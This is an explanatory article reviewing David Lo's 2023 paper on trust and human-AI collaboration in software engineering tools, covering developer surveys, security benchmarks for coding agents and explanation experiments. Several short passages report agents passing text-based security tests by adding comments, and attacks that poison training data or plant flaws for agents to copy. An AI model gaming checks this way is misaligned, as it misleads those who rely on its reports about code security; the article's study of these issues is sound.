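# David Lo's 2023 paper on trustworthy and synergistic AI for software engineering

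## What is the paper, and why does it say trust holds back AI coding tools?

David Lo's *Trustworthy and Synergistic Artificial Intelligence for Software Engineering* (2023) is a vision paper about AI tools that help people build software. Lo argues that these tools face two main obstacles: developers do not trust them enough, and the tools do not yet work well with developers. He proposes nine research directions on trust and six on collaboration, and describes a future, "Software Engineering 2.0", in which people and autonomous AI agents build software as one workforce. The paper reports no new experiments and relies on earlier studies, several of which Lo co-wrote.

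### Origins

The paper began as *Trustworthy and Synergistic AI4SE*, a ten-minute talk that Lo gave in Melbourne on 17 May 2023, in the Future of Software Engineering track of the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). The talk's abstract is mostly about the future workforce, in which "bots" turn from smart tools into smart workmates. Lo then wrote up the argument, drawing on the panel discussion that closed the session, and released a preprint that September. The IEEE published the paper in the conference proceedings, on pages 69 to 85.

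Lo joined Singapore Management University in 2008, the year he finished his doctorate, and has held its OUB Chair in computer science since July 2023. He is a fellow of the ACM and the IEEE, two large professional societies in computing, and had published more than 400 papers on AI for software engineering by the time of the talk.

Parts of the paper come from a successful grant proposal to Singapore's National Research Foundation. The grant funds a project called TrustedSEERs, short for Trusted Software Engineering Expert AdvisoRs. Alistair Jones described the project in a university article in February 2023, three months before the talk, and the article already contains much of the paper's argument. Lo told Jones that engineers expect a great deal of a tool's recommendations before they will adopt it, and he divided the factors behind trust into two sets. Intrinsic factors concern the tool's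 own output, in particular whether it can explain its recommendations. Extrinsic factors concern its compliance with outside rules and its resistance to attack. The paper keeps this division and adds accuracy to the intrinsic factors. In February, Lo was mainly thinking of tools that make recommendations by learning from records of past development work, and most of the paper's evidence on trust also comes from tools of this older kind.

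Lo uses the term artificial intelligence for software engineering (AI4SE) for AI methods that help people specify, write, test and maintain software. He counts data mining and information retrieval as AI, along with machine learning, and traces three waves of the field since the mid-2000s. The first was a wave of data. GitHub, which hosts code, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, both launched in 2008 and made public the kind of material that companies had mostly kept to themselves. In the second wave, during the 2010s, researchers applied deep learning to tasks such as defect prediction and code suggestion, though some studies found that simpler methods did as well or better. The third wave, which Lo dates from Google's BERT in 2018, is based on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and code. This wave did the most to bring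 the field's research into practical use. By 2023 many practitioners, Lo's word for people who build software professionally, were using GitHub Copilot, Amazon CodeWhisperer or ChatGPT, mainly to write code.

### From accuracy to trust to adoption

Lo starts from the premise that if AI tools for software engineering (AI4SE) "are not trusted by practitioners, they will not be adopted." He ties trust to efficacy, meaning a tool's capability and its likelihood of giving accurate results. A small gain in accuracy may not change trust, but beyond some critical threshold, trust and good collaboration can both rise sharply. Lo concludes that researchers should keep improving accuracy even when users seem not to notice. He warns that if the trust problem goes unsolved, enthusiasm for the tools may fade as it did in the "AI winters", the periods between the 1970s and the mid-2000s when hopes for AI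 collapsed.

The threshold makes the theory hard to refute. If a tool improves every year and still nobody trusts it, that is consistent with the theory, because the tool may not have reached the threshold yet. Testing the theory requires a separate estimate of the threshold, and Lo takes his from research on fault localization.

A fault localization tool ranks the places in a program most likely to contain a bug. It usually works from a set of tests, some passing and some failing, and a record of which lines each test ran. Tarantula, one of the methods Lo cites, gives each line *s* a score:

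suspiciousness(*s*) = (failed(*s*) / F) ÷ (failed(*s*) / F + passed(*s*) / P)

F and P are the total numbers of failing and passing tests, and failed(*s*) and passed(*s*) are the numbers of each that ran the line. Suppose two tests fail and eight pass. A line run by both failing tests and two of the passing tests scores 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. A line run by all ten tests scores 0.5. The programmer checks the lines in order, from the highest score to the lowest.

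For *Practitioners' expectations on automated fault localization*, Kochhar, Xia and colleagues (2016) asked 386 practitioners in more than 30 countries what they expected from tools that list likely bug locations, and compared the answers with techniques that researchers had published over the previous five years. Lo, a co-author of the survey, reports that a tool would have to place the bug among its top five suggestions at least 90% of the time before 90% of practitioners would adopt it.

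That is a demanding standard, but it is weak evidence for a tipping point. The respondents were predicting their own behavior. They also differ in how much accuracy they require, so the share willing to adopt a tool rises along a curve as accuracy improves. Lo's figure is one point near the top of that curve, and a single point can't show whether the curve is steep anywhere, as a tipping point would require.

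### What the older studies measured

Lo also relies on a survey of Microsoft employees that he, Nagappan and Zimmermann reported in *How Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Software Engineering Research* (2015). They invited 3,000 randomly chosen technical employees to judge short summaries of research papers, and 512 replied. The summaries covered 571 papers from five years of leading conferences. Each participant received 40 at random and could call an idea essential, worthwhile, unimportant or unwise, or say that they did not understand it. Of the 17,913 ratings, 15% were "I don't understand". Among the rest, 71% were favorable. The favorable share was lower among the most experienced quarter of participants (64%) than among the least experienced (75%).

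Lo cites one respondent to this survey, who feared "potentially disastrous results" if automation went wrong. The remark shows that the worry existed, but the survey was not designed to find out whether it kept anyone from using a tool. Participants were rating ideas from papers, and many of those ideas had never become products. A follow-up question asked people why they had called an idea unwise, and 173 explained. Lo and colleagues also decided not to ask about willingness to adopt, because earlier research had tied adoption to social, cultural and educational factors that often have little to do with the research itself. That decision was sensible in 2015, but it fits poorly with the 2023 paper's unqualified premise that a lack of trust holds back AI coding tools.

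Two debugging experiments measured behavior more directly. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso had people debug two errors with and without a fault localization tool. The tool's ranked list of likely fault locations did not help them diagnose the errors faster or better, even though such tools scored well on the measures researchers used at the time. Five years later, Xia, Bao and colleagues, including Lo, revisited the question in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, using professional developers and real bugs from large systems. Lo summarizes the result as a significant boost in performance when the tool consistently puts the right location in its top five or ten.

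The two findings are compatible if accuracy determines whether a ranked list saves or wastes time. This supports the half of Lo's argument about efficacy. But he cites these results as evidence about trust, when they measure how well people debugged. An accurate tool might help people directly, and trust might grow later as a result.

Better support for the premise comes from outside AI. Lo cites two studies in which professionals avoided static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, partly because of frequent false alarms. This fits the theory that unreliable output leads to disuse. Lo compares it to the boy who cried wolf, whom people stopped believing after repeated false warnings.

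Lo had only early evidence about LLM tools. Pearce and colleagues, in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022), found security vulnerabilities in many of the code snippets that GitHub Copilot produced. A 2023 study that Lo co-wrote found that ChatGPT's code often failed to compile or crashed, especially on newer programming tasks that its training data may not have covered. These results are now dated, since the models behind them are several generations old. They also fit Lo's argument poorly when he cited them, because he describes the same products as widely adopted. Security flaws are a reason to distrust a tool, but developers in 2023 were evidently using these tools anyway.

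### Trust, trustworthiness and use

The word "trust" is part of the difficulty. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) insist on separating trust, an attitude a person holds, from trustworthiness, a property of whatever the person might trust. Philosophers and psychologists have long drawn this distinction. Copilot's vulnerabilities affect its trustworthiness, but a developer who doesn't know about them may still trust it completely. The most common definition of trust in the literature Baltes and colleagues review comes from the psychologist Roger Mayer and colleagues, who in 1995 defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not one can monitor that party.

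Software engineering papers that mention trust rarely define it or use an established model of it. Baltes and colleagues searched 2,670 full papers published in leading conferences and journals between 2022 and 2024 and found 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined it, and one used an established model. In the neighboring field of information systems, 20 of the 24 papers they examined built on such a model. Their search excluded vision papers, so Lo's was not in the sample, but he also defines synergy without defining trust, though the first of his nine research directions is to better explain what shapes trust.

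The omission matters because some researchers equate trust with adoption or with the rate at which developers accept a tool's suggestions, as in several studies with authors from Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Under that definition, Lo's premise is true automatically and can't explain why developers reject a tool's output. The premise could be false if trust is instead an attitude. Baltes and colleagues think the evidence already suggests the premise is false, since many developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants and use them anyway.

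Stack Overflow's annual surveys of developers are the largest regular source on both attitude and use. In Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share using AI tools climbs from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Over the last of those years trust moved the other way. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI output in 2025, down from 43%. Some of the fall may be an artifact, because Stack Overflow added a neutral answer to the question that year. The gap between use and trust is too wide for that to explain. Suppose that everyone who trusted the tools also used them. Then 79% minus 33%, or about 46% of respondents, were still using tools whose accuracy they would not say they trusted. (The sum assumes that much the same people answered both questions.)

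People who use AI more often are more likely to trust it. In 2025, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026). People may use a tool more because they trust it, or come to trust it through use, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Even so, about half of the daily users did not report trusting AI.

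The newest results, in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), come from 30,903 responses. Salivio (2026), in *Stack Overflow survey finds developers wary of AI tools*, reports that 65.9% of respondents used coding assistants or agents, while 17.2% used no AI tools. Among people who use coding assistants or agents, 73% do so every day. This time respondents could attach conditions to their trust, and 14,304 answered the question.

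| When respondents trust AI output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

This result can't be compared with the one from 2025, because the earlier question asked how much people trusted the accuracy of the output and had no conditional answers. Stack Overflow still presents it as a huge rise in trust, by counting everyone who expressed any kind of trust. Respondents are also volunteers and may not represent developers in general, a caution that Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) applies to the whole series.

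The 2026 totals alone do not seriously challenge Lo's claim that a lack of trust holds back AI coding tools. Only 12.3% of developers distrust AI for most work, and all of them could be among the 17.2% who use no AI tools. The 48% who rely on AI output only after checking it are harder to reconcile with his claim. Under Mayer's definition they hardly trust AI at all, and some philosophers hold that monitoring rules trust out. The most common attitude among developers in 2026 is therefore closer to supervised reliance than to trust, and it goes together with heavy use.

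This behavior is reasonable because checking code can take much less time than writing it. Suppose a piece of code takes an hour to write by hand and ten minutes to check. A developer who tries the AI first spends ten minutes checking, and then the full hour if the output is wrong. If the output is right with probability *p*, the expected time is 10 + 60(1 − *p*) minutes, which is less than 60 whenever *p* is above one in six. An AI that is right one time in five would therefore save time on average, even though nobody would trust a colleague with that record. Fault localization tools saved less work, because a correct answer only told programmers where to look and they still had to make the repair. Lo's 90% threshold may describe those tools fairly well and still be a poor guide to code generators.

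The calculation assumes that the check catches every error, but real checks miss some. Baltes and colleagues describe a shift that can follow, which they call "trust laundering". Developers come to rely on tests and code review to catch the assistant's mistakes, so weak trust in the output turns into strong trust in the pipeline around it. The harm from a missed bug also tends to arrive late and fall on somebody else, such as a reviewer, a security team or the users. An individual developer can therefore feel little personal risk even when the organization's risk is considerable, so heavy use of the tools is poor evidence that they deserve it.

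Lo can answer some of this. He says that trust is dynamic and that tools must keep practitioners' confidence over time, which suggests that the premise is about lasting use. People may try a tool they distrust and drop it later. So far, however, use has grown in each year for which the surveys allow a comparison. He could also say that LLM tools have become accurate enough to cross the threshold, but then reported trust should have risen along with use, and it did not rise from 2024 to 2025.

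Lo's warning about novices holds up better. He worries that beginners will expect flawless results and rely on the tools too much, which concedes that people can use a tool more than its reliability justifies. The surveys mildly support this concern. In 2025, 37.4% of people learning to code reported moderate or high trust, slightly above the figure for developers as a whole, and Stack Overflow finds distrust highest among experienced developers. But higher trust is a mistake only where the tool is less reliable than the beginner supposes, and the surveys did not measure that.

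Distrust limits what developers hand over to AI tools and how much of it they leave unchecked, but the broader premise that they won't adopt tools they don't trust does not hold. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) suggests which tasks they hold back. When developers work with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they already know and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% let it deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems in production, where a mistake reaches users before anyone can review it.

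## What would make AI coding tools trustworthy?

Lo's plan for earning developers' trust has nine directions, labeled T1 to T9. Two concern what causes trust and how to keep people from relying on untrustworthy tools. The other seven aim to improve the tools, and follow his division between intrinsic factors (a tool's output) and extrinsic ones (outside rules and attacks).

| Direction | Group | What researchers should build or measure |
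|---|---|---|
| T1 | Trust itself | The factors that make developers trust a tool |
| T2 | Trust itself | Ways to detect faulty output, and to evaluate, audit and accredit tools |
| T3 | Intrinsic | Accuracy measures that reflect what affects users' trust |
| T4 | Intrinsic | More capable tools, using LLMs and other methods |
| T5 | Intrinsic | Explanations fitted to the task and the user |
| T6 | Intrinsic | Arguments, evidence and guarantees for a recommendation |
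| T7 | Extrinsic | Protection of private code and data |
| T8 | Extrinsic | Compliance with software licenses |
| T9 | Extrinsic | Resistance to attack |

### Causing trust and deserving it

Lo wants interviews, surveys, controlled experiments and field studies to find out what drives trust (T1), because practitioners may be wrong about what influences them. He also distinguishes trust from expectation, which weakens his own use of the survey on fault localization, since it asked people what they expected from a tool.

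His main example of the research he wants is an interview study. Johnson, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Make Your Tools Sparkle with Trust*, spoke to 18 engineers, 12 at Microsoft and six elsewhere, and sorted the influences on their trust into five groups:

- personal factors, such as the reputation of whoever recommends the tool;
- interaction, including how easily an engineer can check the output;
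- control, such as having the final say over a change;
- properties of the system, such as correctness and consistency;
- expectations, such as whether the code matches the project's style.

The interviews suggested that being easy to check and having visible safety practices may matter more for AI tools than for ordinary ones. This fits the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, in which the largest group of developers trusted AI output only when they could easily verify it. But the interviewees were a convenience sample, and they were recalling past experience rather than performing tasks for the study.

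One item on the list is "polished presentation". An engineer told Johnson and colleagues that small visual inconsistencies could make him think a tool was poorly made. Polish may be a reasonable sign of careful work, but a vendor can add it without making the tool's suggestions more accurate. Vendors can therefore use research on what causes trust to win trust for a bad tool as much as for a good one.

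Lo considers preventing misplaced trust (T2) especially urgent for LLMs, whose mistakes often read well. He cites a 2023 study he co-wrote, in which ChatGPT's answers to technical questions were almost as fluent as people's but often much less useful. The goal is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the tool can do. Baltes and colleagues describe two related properties from Lee and See's work on automation. Resolution is how much trust changes when a tool's capability changes, and specificity is how finely trust varies with the situation. A developer who relies on an assistant for a sorting function but not for a login system has highly specific trust.

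Calibrating trust requires good information, so Lo asks for continual, unbiased evaluation, along with audits and accreditation. Philosophers of trust offer a reason why evaluation should be independent. As Baltes and colleagues explain, a person who relies on performance reports may be justified in trusting a tool and still be wrong, because the reports could be forged. A vendor could also mislead people by choosing tests selectively.

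Other attempts at calibration aim to change how users behave. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews research that found people over-rely on AI less often when they must engage with a task before seeing the AI's answer, though this takes more effort. In one study, highlighting code according to the probability the model assigned it did not change programmers' behavior. This is unsurprising, because improbable code, such as an unusual variable name, can still be correct. Cues that flag likely errors did direct programmers' attention to them.

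Both kinds of miscalibration matter when developers review a pull request, a proposed change that someone must approve before it enters a project. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that reviewers may approve plausible AI-written code without checking it carefully enough, or reject useful code despite having enough evidence to accept it. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how risky the change is.

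### Accuracy as users experience it

A tool can score well on accuracy and still waste its users' time. Suppose the first real bug is fourth on a tool's ranked list of suspected bugs. Top-five accuracy, the share of lists with a correct answer in the first five places, counts this list as a success. The number of initial false alarms, a measure Huang, Xia and Lo proposed in 2019, counts the wrong suggestions before the first right one, so this list scores three. Lo recommends both measures (T3). Practitioners often look only at the top few suggestions, and their first impressions affect whether they trust the tool.

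The two measures can favor different tools. If tool A always ranks the real bug fourth, and tool B ranks it first in eight cases out of ten and sixth in the other two, then tool A has a top-five accuracy of 100% and tool B has 80%. Only tool A meets the 90% threshold from the fault localization survey. But a programmer working down the list would check three false alarms before reaching each bug with tool A, and an average of one with tool B. It would take an experiment to find out which tool people would trust more.

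Lo also favors measures that account for developer effort. A tool that makes the developer read 2,000 lines of code to find a bug helps less than one that narrows the search to 50.

### Working code and secure code

Ranked lists matter less for AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps and usually deliver a finished change. The obvious measure here is whether the code works, and by that measure, work toward more capable tools (T4) has gone well. In 2023 Lo noted that researchers had applied LLMs to only a few software tasks, and that the models performed badly when their input changed slightly or involved newly released libraries or rare cases. He suggested extending LLMs to areas such as software design and combining them with program analysis and testing.

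Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, show how much agents can now do and what they miss. They built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. The three tasks for each vulnerability were to fill in a function, write a whole file, and rebuild a larger part of the program, averaging 4,120 lines. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and replayed an attack against the running program.

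The six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. So at least 65% of each agent's working solutions failed the security tests. No agent succeeded on all three versions of a vulnerability more than 12% of the time.

These figures do not estimate how much ordinary AI-written code is insecure, because every task came from a place where an earlier version of the software had a security flaw, and Wu and colleagues favored difficult cases. The benchmark also shows how hard it is to get the unbiased evaluation that Lo wants. Some of its creators belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, and one of the six models they tested was a Qwen model that had helped write the tests and instructions. It ranked in the middle, so Wu and colleagues saw no sign that it had benefited.

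Lo co-wrote the benchmark *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which was partly funded by the grant behind his 2023 paper. The researchers traced vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs back to the changes that introduced them. In each of the benchmark's 105 tasks, they gave an agent one of these projects and a description of the original change. The best combination of agent and model wrote correct code on 46.7% of the tasks, and code that was both correct and secure on 23.8%.

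The researchers chose 105 tasks in which the human developer's version contained the vulnerability, so that result does not show that agents are more careless than people. A fair comparison would also need tasks that people had completed safely. The 23.8% and 25.1% figures come from benchmarks with different tasks, so their similarity does not indicate a lack of progress from 2025 to 2026.

Both studies count against trusting AI code on the grounds that it is easy to check. Wu and colleagues give the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made archive write files outside the importer's own folder. A developer who tries it on a few normal archives will see it work and miss the flaw, because those tests cover only what agents already do well.

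### When an explanation should lower trust

Lo argues that recommendations without explanations can reduce trust, and he asks for explanations suited to the task and the user's expertise (T5). A newcomer may need to know what a library does, while its maintainer may only want to know why the tool changed one line.

The evidence that explanations raise trust is mixed. Baltes and colleagues report that explanations do not consistently raise trust and in many cases lower it. This counts against explanations only if more trust is always better. Suppose 70% of an assistant's bug fixes are right, and a developer gives each one a 70% chance of being right. The explanation of one fix reveals that it assumes a list is never empty, and the developer knows that the list sometimes is. The developer's trust in that fix should fall sharply. A good explanation of a correct fix should raise trust in it.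 Average trust may then stay the same while the developer makes better decisions.

An explanation can also raise trust when it shouldn't. Baltes and colleagues note that people sometimes trust a system because it gives the illusion of an explanation, and *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites experiments in which explanations made people rely on the AI more, whether or not it was right. Researchers therefore need to measure whether explanations help people distinguish good advice from bad.

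A recent experiment is similar to this but does not include the bad advice. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people with programming experience to judge nine proposed changes to a Python project. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Participants saw three changes at each level of explanation.

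| What participants saw | Stated trust, out of 5 | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Recommendation, reasons and explanations tied to the code | 3.99 | 77.5% |

Participants reported the most trust in the fullest explanations but agreed most often with the shorter ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that extra detail gave people more to dispute. But the drop in agreement from 89.2% to 77.5% could be chance, since it was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. A flaw in how they shuffled the tasks also paired some changes with some levels of explanation too often.

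The larger limitation is that the AI's recommendation always matched the project's actual decision, so the experiment can't show whether explanations expose errors. It does suggest that a bad explanation can undermine a correct recommendation. One participant found the AI's reasoning plausible but thought it contradicted the recommendation to reject, and so accepted a change that the project had rejected. Gao and colleagues propose a follow-up that would mix correct and flawed recommendations at each level of explanation.

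### From argument to evidence

Under the last intrinsic direction (T6), tools should support their recommendations with arguments, evidence and, where possible, guarantees. In Lo's example, a tool flags a piece of code as vulnerable. Its argument is that the code resembles fragments on GitHub that experienced developers later fixed to remove a known kind of weakness. It then generates an input that exploits the flaw.

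Resemblance to code in other programs is weaker evidence than a working exploit because it uses facts about those programs to guess about this one. Two fragments can look alike but differ in ways that matter. For example, one project may check the length of every input before the fragment receives it, so the dangerous case never arises. A working exploit is direct evidence about the program in question, since the developer can run it and watch the program fail without having to trust the tool's judgment.

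Finding an exploit is stronger evidence than failing to find one, since a failed search doesn't prove that the code is safe. But an exploit that works in a test may need an input that no outsider could send to the real system.

Chen and colleagues show why it matters to run code when testing its security. They searched the agents' code for new security problems with a static analysis tool, then examined 120 of the flagged programs by hand. Only 11.4% were truly vulnerable, while 39.0% could be dangerous under particular conditions and 49.6% were false alarms. They therefore called such code "suspicious" and reserved "vulnerable" for code in which a test program had triggered the flaw. Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness in some existing security tests, which inspected the text of the code. An agent could sometimes pass them by adding the right comments, so security experts rewrote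 the tests to attack the running program.

Guarantees go further than tests, which cover only the cases somebody tried. Lo's example is a proven upper limit on a library's running time. Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software*, want AI to write a precise specification with the user's help, then the program, then a proof that the program meets the specification. A computer can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Until now the obstacle has been the work of writing proofs. CompCert, a verified compiler that Airbus uses for aircraft control systems, needed about 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of code.

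Even if proofs became easier to produce, the specification would remain the weak point. Brun and colleagues acknowledge that a proof has limited value if the specification is wrong or incomplete. A developer could prove that the document importer reads every valid archive correctly and still release the flaw, because the specification did not limit where the importer may write files.

### Privacy, licenses and attacks

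The extrinsic directions concern harm that a tool can cause even when its code works. Companies that send private code to an outside AI service need assurance that the service will not keep it or reveal it to other customers (T7). Lo suggests several remedies:

- running the model in a protected part of a processor that shields the data from the rest of the machine;
- compressing models so that companies can run them on their own servers;
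- federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

Lo also wants models that can forget a person's contributions without extensive retraining, to respect the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. Some of these aims may conflict with accuracy, since a model small enough to run locally may be less capable.

License compliance (T8) matters because an assistant can reproduce code whose license doesn't permit the user's intended use. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License, for example, requires anyone who distributes a program built on the licensed code to share the program's source code on the same terms. A company that unknowingly puts such code into a closed-source product risks infringing copyright. Lo proposes taking licenses into account during training and checking each suggestion for close matches with licensed code.

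Resistance to attack (T9) means protecting the tool from people who try to manipulate it, for example by making small changes to its input or by planting harmful examples in public code to poison its training data. Lo asks for a broad assessment of such threats and for ways to detect and repair the damage. His list has no separate direction for tools that write insecure code without an attacker's help, a problem that falls mainly under accuracy.

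The two problems can combine. Agents search a project's existing code for functions to reuse, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) finds that agents carry weaknesses from that code into new code. An attacker who slipped a flaw into a project might therefore get an agent to copy it.

### What has advanced, and what resists measurement

*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Ray and colleagues, 2026) treats trustworthiness as a property of the system, as Baltes and colleagues do, and lists the qualities that justify relying on it. Lo instead groups the factors that might influence a practitioner's trust. Both approaches include accuracy, explanations and privacy. They differ on polish, which can win trust without justifying it, and on qualities that users may not notice at first, such as whether people can still maintain the code years later. Aleti and colleagues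 also include a tool's ability to recognize and communicate its own uncertainty. None of Lo's nine directions is devoted to that, although it would help with calibration.

They add that some of what matters for trust is hard to measure, and that some of it may emerge only after people and AI have worked together for a long time. This helps explain the uneven progress on Lo's list. The search for more capable tools has advanced most, partly because a computer can test whether code works. The use of evidence from running programs has also advanced, at least in research, where both security benchmarks depend on it.

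The research directions on what drives trust and how to measure it have advanced least. Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, reviewed 88 papers, only 18 of them about LLMs in software engineering, and surveyed 25 practitioners. They found that researchers defined trust loosely, measured it inconsistently and had no standard metrics. Their search ended in November 2024, but measurement was still a problem in the 2026 code review experiment, where the questionnaire and participants' decisions gave conflicting results. Brun and colleagues report that such disagreements are common. Work on explanations is also at an early stage, and Gao and colleagues found very little of it on code review.

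Progress on privacy and licensing is harder to judge from outside. A benchmark can test whether an agent's code works, but not whether the vendor keeps a customer's files or had permission to use the code it trained the agent on.

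## How should people and AI share software work?

A developer can trust an AI tool and still gain nothing from it, for instance if it does a job she already does just as well. Lo therefore treats trust as only part of the problem. His larger aim is synergy, which he defines as collaboration that achieves more than the sum of what each party contributes individually. He lists five barriers to synergy besides a lack of trust, then six research directions (S1 to S6), the first five of which roughly match the barriers.

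| Barrier | Example | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Help that experts don't need | In the 2015 Microsoft survey, more experienced respondents called more research ideas unimportant | S1: map the strengths and weaknesses of people and tools |
| Interrupted concentration | Users found Clippy, Microsoft's animated office assistant, annoying and disruptive | S2: fit help to the flow of work |
| Resistance to change | A fault localization tool requires programmers to consult a ranked list, which they may never have done before | S3: study how teams adapt |
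| Tools built for small tasks | A tool detects duplicate bug reports, while its user is thinking about the whole path from code to release | S4: support whole workflows |
| Poor communication | Colleagues draw sketches and remember past conversations, while a fault localization tool takes in test records and returns one list | S5: widen communication |

The sixth direction (S6) is to study teams of several people and several agents. Teams build most software, but in 2023 most studies looked at one person using one tool, and most tools were designed for one person.

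### Experts set a higher bar

Lo calls the first barrier *piscem natare doces*, Latin for "you are teaching a fish to swim". The pattern in the Microsoft survey was statistically significant, but it concerned research ideas. A study at Adobe looked at an actual tool.

Jarman, Berry and colleagues, including Lo, tested in *Legion* (2022) whether the developers of Adobe Analytics could use BugLocator, a tool that ranks the source files most likely to contain a reported bug. The developers had set minimum levels of accuracy, which Zamfirov (2022) reports in *A literature review on different types of empirically evaluated bug localization approaches*. Developers new to a project's code repository wanted a faulty file among the top ten suggestions for at least 70% of bugs. Those who knew the repository wanted one among the top five for at least 80%.

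BugLocator fell short because it ranked a faulty file in its top ten for only about 56% of bugs. Jarman and colleagues then combined many differently configured copies of it into a tool called Legion, which raised the figure to 76.8%. That was good enough for the newcomers, but Zamfirov notes that Legion still failed the stricter test.

Lo describes the two groups as junior and experienced practitioners, while Zamfirov describes them by both experience and familiarity with the code. These can differ, since a senior engineer who changes teams is new to the code, while a junior one may know a small project thoroughly. If familiarity is what raises developers' expectations of a tool, the tool should adapt to a person's history with the project and ignore their job title.

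For experts, Lo suggests a tool that gives results only when they are likely to meet the experts' standard. Suppose half of all bugs have detailed reports, and a tool puts a faulty file in its top five for 85% of those bugs and 35% of the rest, or 60% overall. It could satisfy Adobe's stricter group by giving results only for the detailed reports. Experts would then get no help with the other half of their bugs, which may well be the harder half.

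### Dividing the tasks

Lo applies the same idea of matching help to ability when he describes collaboration as a task assignment problem (S1). Researchers would measure how well each person and each agent does each small task, then assign the tasks to maximize total efficacy.

Lo gives no formula, so the one below and its numbers are only an illustration. Let e(*w*, *t*) be worker *w*'s score on task *t*, and let x(*w*, *t*) be 1 if that worker gets the task and 0 otherwise. Each task goes to exactly one worker, and the aim is to choose the x values that maximize

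total efficacy = Σ e(*w*, *t*) · x(*w*, *t*)

where the sum runs over all workers and tasks. Take one person, one agent and three tasks:

| Task | Person | Agent | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 (person) |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 (agent) |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 (person) |
| Total | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The best split scores far less than 4.3, the sum of the two workers' separate totals. This would be true of any positive scores, because the split collects only the higher score on each task, and the higher of two positive numbers is always less than their sum. Assignment by itself therefore cannot produce synergy as Lo defines it. If 1 is a perfect score, nothing could produce it here, since three perfect results add up to only 3. A more practical test is whether the team outscores its best member working alone, which this team does by 0.2.

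Having to check the agent's work can easily erase that gain. Suppose the effort of checking task 2 takes 0.3 off the agent's score, leaving 0.5. The person scores 0.6, so the task goes back to the person and the total returns to 2.3. The same happens whenever checking takes more than 0.2 off the score, unless it also corrects enough mistakes to make up for it.

Strict synergy is possible, but it requires skills that differ sharply and steps that depend on each other. The argument against it assumes that the scores add up, but Lo points out that software tasks often form long chains, in which one failed step can ruin the result. Suppose a job has two steps. The person succeeds at the first 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and the agent's rates are reversed. If failures are independent, either one alone finishes 9% of jobs (0.9 × 0.1). If each takes the step they are good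 at, they finish 81%, far above the 18% that their separate results add up to.

### Who knows when AI helps?

Any such assignment needs reliable scores, and developers' own impressions are a poor source of them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

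On the tasks that allowed AI, these developers chose for themselves when to use it. Because they thought the tools were saving time, they had little reason to stop. They also knew their code well, like the Adobe group with the higher bar.

The trial was small, and the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old, so the 19% slowdown doesn't show how current tools affect developers' speed. It was also measured on only one kind of work. *Echoes of AI* (2025) lists earlier experiments in other settings, including a widely cited one in which 95 freelance programmers built a web server in JavaScript. It also mentions an average speedup of 21% that was not significant after researchers controlled for developers' proficiency and familiarity with the task.

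Developers also care about more than efficacy. Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues surveyed Microsoft developers in July 2025 about the tasks they wanted AI to help with, and analyzed 860 responses (*AI Where It Matters*, 2025). Developers rated their tasks on value, fit with their professional identity, accountability for the outcome, and mental effort, and these ratings predicted how open they were to AI. Developers used AI heavily for core work such as coding and testing and wanted it to improve there. They also wanted relief from chores such as documentation and operations, but set clear limits on AI in work built on identity and relationships, such as mentoring.

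Dividing tasks between people and AI to maximize efficacy could take away the work people most want to keep. Choudhuri and colleagues cite industry evidence of a similar effect, in which developers who use AI report more satisfaction but spend less time on work they consider valuable. Their own survey covered a single company and excluded people with no experience of AI tools, so it may understate how much work developers want to keep for themselves.

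### Interruptions and adjustment

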